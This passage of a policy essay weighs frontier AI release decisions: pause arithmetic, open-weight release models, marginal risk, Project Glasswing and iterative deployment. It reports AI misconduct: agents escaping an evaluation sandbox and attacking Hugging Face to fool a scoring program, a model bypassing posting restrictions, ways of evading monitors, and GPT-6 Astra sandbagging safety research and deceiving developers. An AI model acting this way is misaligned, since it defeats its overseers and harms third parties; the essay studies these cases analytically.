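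Compliance is harder to assume when companies help to write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's own company is winning the race.

### Lower estimates of the risk

Many people consider 75 percent far too high an estimate of the risk. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He repeats the calculation for risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent at full speed, assuming that a year's pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. The pause would lower a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent.

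The productivity limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same in these reruns only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion to the risk. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the ceiling is 0.0018 a month instead of 0.0492. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, the promises would be much easier to keep. With a 25 percent risk, the final hazard would have to fall 12-fold instead of 57-fold, which would take at least 10.5 months, and the productivity limit would drop to 0.35. With a 5 percent risk, the hazard would only have to halve, and the promises could be kept even if safety research were about a tenth as productive as assumed.

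## Releasing model weights that cannot be recalled

Foreign competition limits how long Gan's labs can delay development. It also affects whether a developer should release a single finished model, because withholding it prevents little harm if attackers can soon get an equally capable one elsewhere. The decision is hardest for open weights, which nobody can take back.

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model, but a developer can't suspend a model whose weights it has published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and strengthen safeguards. Users gain privacy, the freedom to adapt the model, and a version that no provider can change or discontinue.

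### Whom withholding delays

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares how long attackers and defenders would take to get an equivalent capability if a developer withheld a model's weights. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's output, buy access through middlemen or use a foreign model. Many defenders, such as small hospitals, have fewer options.

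Each group obtains a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to a group, releasing the weights today raises the group's expected capability at that date by

q × e^(−λt).

In the main example, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders have a substitute. Release would give the capability to the other 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders, so withholding delays defenders more.

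The reverse happens if attackers need five years on average and defenders only eight months, perhaps because the defenders are large software companies with access to other strong models. After a year, 82 percent of attackers and 22 percent of defenders would still lack the capability. Release would then add 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

Who gains more from release depends on how useful the capability is to each side, as well as on how quickly each could find a substitute. If attackers need six months to find one and defenders need two years, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release helps attackers slightly more, by 0.68 units compared with 0.61. It also helps opportunistic attackers, who lack the money or skill to find a substitute and so gain almost the full capability.

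### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model. Under defender-first access, selected defenders use it for a set period before the weights become public. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

The value of defender-first access with a waiting period of τ years is

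W = B − J₁ − e^(−ρτ) × (J₂ + I) − K × τ.

B is the discounted benefit of using the model before and after public release. J₁ is the harm before release, and J₂ is the harm afterward, valued at the release date. I is a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights, K is the yearly delay cost, and ρ is the discount rate. Harm grows as attackers become more capable relative to defenders, and opportunistic misuse adds to it.

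The example uses a discount rate of 35 percent and a delay cost of 0.10 a year. Selected defenders need 4.8 months on average to put protection in place, and they provide about half the defensive reach of a public release. Safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 percent less effective, and sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards. All amounts are in arbitrary units. The totals below are Commey's, and the other columns are calculated from the model's equations and inputs.

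| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Delay cost | Loss from irreversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first access for 1.72 years, then open weights with safeguards | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.17 | 0.21 | −1.07 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

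Defender-first access performs best by a narrow margin. Controlled access and open weights with safeguards lead to almost the same harm, because better-equipped defenders offset the additional misuse of open weights. Open weights do better than controlled access because of their large assumed benefits from privacy, competition and local control. If their advantage in benefits were only about half as large as assumed, the two policies would tie.

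The best policy also depends on the attackers. With the other inputs unchanged, open weights with safeguards are best under the equations if sophisticated attackers need less than about nine months on average to find a substitute. Defender-first access is best from there up to about six and a half years, and controlled access is best beyond that. If there is more opportunistic misuse, defender-first or controlled access becomes more favorable. Minimal restrictions are best only when there is so little misuse that safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users.

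Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44 percent of them, defender-first access in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, because the inputs are illustrative rather than measured. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access was best in 32 percent of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

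The developer in the model chooses a policy at the start and learns nothing afterward that could change it. The model therefore represents irreversibility only as a fixed penalty, much like the shadow tax that Fisher and Hanemann described. In the shuttle example, the right penalty depended on how much the city expected to learn. Here the penalty is an input, set at 0.38, and it would have to rise to about 0.73 before controlled access matched open weights with safeguards. A developer that expected to discover serious flaws through limited use would have reason to set it above 0.38.

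### When a head start is useful

Defender-first access gives a head start only if defenders finish installing protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With the inputs in the main example, the chance is 72 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one wouldn't succeed noticeably more often.

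Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it equally usable for all defenders. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors, which a state agency can afford more easily than a small hospital. When Commey adds delays between release and effective use to the main example, immediate release with safeguards does better than defender-first access only if defenders can start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers.

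Hosted models can also fail defenders who need help quickly. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The incident supports keeping a vetted model available for emergencies, which a hospital or software company could do without anyone publishing the most capable model's weights.

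### How far open models trail

AISI found in July that the best open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but repeating the request overcame the refusals.

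By October, the gap was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities. That estimate came from comparing a newer open model, GLM-5.3, with closed ones. Across all abilities, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to public tests.

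Under the inputs in Commey's example, immediate open release with safeguards would be the better choice if attackers needed only four to seven months to find a substitute. But the gap between release dates is different from the time an attacker needs to find and use a substitute. AISI also warned that its result didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

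Another problem appears when the model's catch-up time is short. In the model, controlled access prevents 96 percent of opportunistic misuse forever, even though a rival could publish an equally capable AI model. Opportunistic attackers could then use the rival's AI model, so withholding the weights would have prevented their attacks only until that date.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra harm a release causes beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the misuse risk of open models this way, compared with closed models and older tools such as web search. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are easy to find online.

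*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework. An analyst specifies the threat, then estimates the existing risk and the existing defenses. The analyst then presents evidence of the additional risk from releasing the weights, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps, and that evidence of additional risk was weak for several kinds of misuse.

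One of their examples of low marginal risk was using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of this ability. Their marginal risk framework allows for this, since they expected the risk to change with models' capabilities and society's defenses, but a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

The answer also depends on what others would publish anyway. Suppose a model would lead to 10 additional successful attacks a month. Over a year, releasing it causes 120 attacks if nobody else would publish a similar model. It causes 60 if a rival would publish one after six months anyway, and none if an equally useful model is already public.

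*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring marginal risk for threats that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. The paper also warns against including rivals' expected releases in the baseline. If two developers each expect the other to publish a dangerous model next week, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no harm. Both then publish, and neither counts the resulting attacks as harm from its own release.

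### Small steps and a rising total

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large increase in total risk. If society suffers 100 serious attacks a year and each new model raises that number by 5 percent, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases there are 163 attacks a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, crediting Alaga and Chen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it a slippery slope to base open-release decisions on comparisons with a developer's previous open releases.

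A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that refusing the eleventh release would not undo the first ten, and that if the eleventh model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, withholding it only deprives legitimate users. But the models in the example each add 5 percent.

Measuring each release against a fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If a regulator limited attacks to 20 percent above the original 100, the fourth release would exceed the limit. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, because a separate allowance for each company would let the total keep rising. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, whose releases would use up the allowance without the regulator's consent.

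*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing models but adds events that trigger a new evaluation after release. It argues that a comparison on the release date can't determine how much harm will follow, because later modifications can weaken a model's safeguards further. Commey similarly recommends a new review when a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when defenders fail to install promised protections. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after such a review, but with open weights can only use the findings to warn defenders and inform the next release.

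*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy allows the company to justify deploying a model by how much risk it adds relative to competitors' models, and lowered the policy's score for this. The evaluation also gave every company less than 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could check, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had used such a clause properly.

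Anthropic made a similar comparison when it objected to the government's order in June, arguing that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. If every company could make that argument about every new model, it would excuse a steady rise in risk.

### Defender-first access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, although it never published the weights. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

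Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people who might not use them safely. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards. It would first test those safeguards on a less dangerous model.

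By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

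The trial therefore showed that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. It was a small-scale case of learning from deployment, in which about 50 organizations discovered the problem within a few weeks. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that some patches may have gone uncounted. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the company for withholding details while so few flaws had been patched, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. Withholding details of unpatched flaws protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking much of the evidence.

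On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the best available tools. It also said that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

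One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the new safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could therefore offer most of the model's benefits without waiting for maintainers to fix every flaw. This would not have worked with open weights, because users could have removed the safeguards.

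The more important deadline for defenders is when attackers can get a similar model without those safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. If attackers took nine months on average and defenders took 4.8 months, as in Commey's example, each defender would have a 65 percent chance of being ready first. The real chance could be lower for organizations that don't yet have access or have to wait for a volunteer to write a patch. In October, Anthropic opened its advanced cybersecurity tools to more security professionals, with three levels of access based on their work.

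## What releasing frontier models has taught so far

Anthropic gradually gave more people access to its strongest models, partly to give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI calls gradual release *iterative deployment* and makes a broader claim for it, that developers learn to make the next system safer by releasing each one and studying how people use it.

### OpenAI's argument

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable English, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

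Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed that caution to a view the company no longer holds. OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing power, and thought the best way to prepare was to treat each system as more dangerous than it looked. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so a developer can learn about the next system from the current one and society has time to adapt. The company concludes that "in the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

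Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history, saying that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that OpenAI shared what it learned at each step. His larger worry, Fortune (2025) reports, is that the new account favors releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof would be hardest to meet for rare and extreme harms, because the best evidence of them often comes only after they occur.

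Staged release has also changed. OpenAI could not undo any stage of GPT-2's release because it had published the weights. It can withdraw its current models, and it now limits who gets which abilities. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public got a version with safeguards, while only a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity features at first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

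The argument depends on lessons from one model applying to the next. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### A flaw the public found

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered people, fueled their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

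By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed its checks. Automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The small group liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

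A bigger trial of the same kind would probably have missed the flaw too. People often like being flattered, so more ratings would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI suspects the flaw arose partly because the update's training had started to reward answers that got a thumbs-up. In the models by Gans and by Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of discovering a harm depends on how many people take part in a trial, but in this case it depended much more on what OpenAI measured.

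I doubt OpenAI needed a public release to find this flaw.

 

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its testers had noticed a symptom. Delaying the release a few weeks to build a sycophancy test, which the company added afterwards, might have been enough to catch the problem. It would have been harder to learn from laboratory tests how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI says it saw less of this use a year earlier and now treats it as a safety matter.

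Withdrawing the update may not have ended the harm. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that even the restored version seems to have contributed to delusions and suicides among users. If so, the five days cover only the time it took to notice the most obvious form of the problem.

Researchers at OpenAI have since tried to find less obvious failures by having AI models read users' conversations for subtle signs that an answer did not help. This method can find problems that users have not noticed. The researchers argue that "unknown unknowns" arise only under the full range of real use.

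### Learning from a model that only employees use

In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it got past its restrictions and also submitted the results to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

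OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

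OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this episode as a success for iterative deployment. The company did learn from the model's use, but the public never had access to it, so the episode is better evidence for letting a small, closely watched group use a model first than for releasing it to everyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

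The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to the investigation, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

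The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine everything that happened. They had over a thousand very long records and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it made no undisclosed removals that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI could have learned about the danger sooner. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not realize what was going on. The economic models assume that once somebody discovers a harm, the people in charge know about it and can respond, but that isn't guaranteed in a large company.

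The evaluation also lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made a model up to 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, after studying the attack and improving its monitors.

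Agents that can act over a network can do harm before their release, contrary to an assumption shared by Bostrom's model and the vehicle models. The research model had no customers when it attacked another company, so no public benefits offset the harm. Gan's state hazard describes this risk better because it doesn't depend on release. A regulator who delayed only the public release would leave this risk in place, and might increase it if the company used the extra time to run more tests with weak safeguards.

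Independent testers had similar trouble. AISI ran tests 122 times across seven models to compare two simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs the agents' actions reached real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the incidents involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Changes to monitoring

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until August 28. It also extended its monitoring, in which AI systems check the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI now required this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools. After a severe alert, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

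Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested the earlier system over three weeks in July and August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. They also found that, when they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

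OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

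The two testers found these gaps without any release or harm to anyone. Their work is an example of learning by waiting, although it required a company willing to show outsiders its code.

### Do lessons carry over to the next model?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after it disclosed its part in the break-in. The table below compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. The first three rows come from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The rest come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and AISI's December network test.

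| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses disguised requests for hacking help | 59 percent | 91.5 percent |
| Goes after decoy targets in a test based on the break-in | 56 percent | never |
| Serious misbehavior flagged in over 54,000 simulated tasks | baseline | about half as often |
| Makes unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations | less often | more often |
| Breaks into AISI's hardest simulated network | never | 11 of 11 completed runs |

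OpenAI's results suggest that it learned a lot from Sol. In the decoy test, which used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the break-in, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its task.

AISI found the opposite in its own simulations, run before Astra's release with the filters that block such attacks turned off. Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5, and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers.

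Both findings could be correct. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of misbehavior OpenAI had just studied, without becoming more careful in general. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Zvi Mowshowitz had raised this objection to iterative deployment in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, his response to OpenAI's July statement. He thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches symptoms is sitting on a time bomb. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a company's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

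Experience with one model is also a poor guide if the next can do something new. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, which security experts had reviewed. Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

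AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to break into a real company. But even years of public use of Sol without such an attack involving Sol would have given little reassurance about Astra.

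Laboratory tests revealed Astra's abilities before its release. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Testers have found it harder to predict what a model will do with its abilities.

OpenAI reported at launch that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. By November, the company had found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research tasks, such as searching for weaknesses in AI systems. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the monitors mostly missed this. That is a serious problem for plans like Gan's, which depend on productive safety research. If AI does much of the research and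 sometimes holds back, the research will be less productive than it appears.

### What AI tutors do to learning

A laboratory test can show whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but not whether a class learns more with it. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 measured the effect on learning, with very different results.

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. That gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

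*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

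The trials differed in too many ways to show what caused the different results. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee students mostly ignored their tutor, so the way a school uses a tutor may matter as much as the software.

The AI tutors in these trials don't fit Acemoglu and Lensman's worry that schools can't stop using AI once they have adopted it. The university can drop its tutor next term, although this won't restore the grades of students who have already taken the course.

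Their worry applies better to ordinary chatbots, which students can use at home whatever their school decides. Students without a tutor in these trials could presumably use chatbots too, so the trials measured the effect of adding a tutor, not AI's overall effect on education. Measuring that would require a comparison group that doesn't use AI, and such groups become harder to find as chatbots spread. Wide adoption can therefore help researchers learn about a harm, but it can also leave them without the comparison group they need to measure it.

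The trials also came more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Gans assumes that society learns automatically as more people adopt AI, but hundreds of millions of people used chatbots for years before researchers ran these comparisons.

### No measured learning rate

Nobody has measured a learning rate for frontier AI. Waymo's record shows crashes per million miles, though it can't show how much the cars improved through driving. No AI developer publishes a comparable rate of harmful incidents per million tasks for successive models.

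The closest evidence concerns safeguards. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that getting past the later one's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. In 2026, its experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

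These results cover different kinds of misuse, so they don't form a trend. They also don't show how much developers learned from public use. The share of disguised hacking requests that got through fell from 41 percent with Sol to 8.5 percent with Astra, but OpenAI attributes the drop to new training techniques, which may not have required any public use.

The drop in flagged misbehavior is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 45 percent of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. A real improvement also might not reduce total harm. If Astra misbehaved half as often per task but people gave it three times as many tasks, there would be 50 percent more incidents.

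AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. Developers could measure safety in a similar way by running the same tests on each new model and publishing how much people had used the previous one. They would still need to determine how much of what they learned came from public use and how much they would have learned in the laboratory anyway. The cleanest comparison would require two similar models, one released and the other kept inside the company, with equal amounts of safety research on both.

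## Running the vehicle model with frontier AI's assumptions

Nobody has measured a learning rate for frontier AI, so RAND's model can't be used to calculate a release date for it. In the toy version of that model, releasing self-driving cars now saves about 408,000 more lives than waiting 20 years. Replacing the toy model's assumptions with frontier AI's, one at a time, shrinks the advantage of early release in some cases and reverses it in others.

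### How the models' assumptions differ

| Model | Source of learning | Reversibility | Baseline | Worst harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Miles driven, by assumption | Later software can improve the cars | Human drivers | Separate fatal crashes | Release slightly better cars early |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time alone | Half of sectors cannot switch back | The old technology | Lasting damage that grows with capability | Adopt over about 40 to 60 years |
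| Gans | Use alone | Full in one version, none in the other | No AI | Damage in proportion to use | Adopt widely if reversible, partly if not |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Use and time | Scale can stop growing but cannot fall | No use | Loss that grows with scale | Cap growth and adjust the cap |
| Bostrom | Research before launch | None after launch | Deaths at today's rate | Everyone now alive dies | Often wait months or a few years |
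| Gan | Research time and compute | None after a loss of control | Full-speed development | Permanent loss of control | Slow down, if safety research is productive enough |
| *Who Does Withholding Delay?* | None after the choice | None for published weights | Substitutes that others would find | Attackers outpace defenders | Depends on who finds substitutes first |

In RAND's model, the cars are already safer than what they replace, keep doing the same job as they improve, and harm people in separate crashes. No other model in the table combines these three assumptions.

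### Adding a catastrophe

Suppose that releasing the cars early adds a probability p of a catastrophe that kills L people. If early release otherwise saves N lives, it still saves more lives on average than waiting when

p < N / L.

With N = 408,000 and L = 1 million, the limit is 41 percent. Self-driving cars could kill a million people at once if, for example, a country had 200 million of them and one in every 200 killed somebody before anyone could stop the fleet. A 41 percent chance of that is hard to believe, so the case for early release still holds.

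The argument fails if there is a small chance of human extinction. With L = 8 billion, the limit drops to 0.005 percent, or about one in 20,000. Safety tests could hardly rule out a risk that small for a new kind of AI.

But frontier AI might also do far more good than self-driving cars. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 3,000 times the number of lives that each year of delay costs in the toy model. If a successful AI would prevent all of those deaths, and a year's delay postponed this by a year, the limit would be

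60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percent.

This limit applies to the risk that a year of waiting would remove, which may be much smaller than the total risk. If an AI has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone today and would have a 2.5 percent chance after another year of research, releasing it now adds half a percentage point of risk, so waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. If the research would lower the risk to 2 percent, waiting would prevent more deaths than it causes.

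### Larger numbers, worse estimates

The potential benefits and harms grow together because an AI that could cure most diseases would have abilities that could also do enormous damage. RAND could start from a yearly count of road deaths, but an estimate for superintelligence has to start from guesses about a system that doesn't exist yet.

Saving 60 million lives a year is close to the most that medicine could achieve. If AI prevented only one death in ten, the limit would fall to 0.075 percent. The limit also falls if the people AI saves don't live much longer. Bostrom considers a case in which a successful launch adds only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left. Someone who dies during the delay then loses 20 years, while an average victim of the catastrophe loses 60, so counting years of life instead of lives lowers the limit to 0.25 percent.

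The risk is even harder to estimate than the benefit. In Gan's model, a year's pause lowers even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to about 2 percent. If a loss of control would kill everyone, that reduction of 3 percentage points is four times the 0.75 percent limit, so the pause is worthwhile. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the pause removes only about 1 point. If it is less than about a fifth as productive, the pause removes less than 0.75 points and leads to more deaths than it prevents.

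Counting only people now alive also favors early release. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's survival instead. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, though he calls any such estimate very speculative. He adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques may therefore not reduce the danger, since these people could respond by deploying AGI sooner.

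### When a new model replaces the old one

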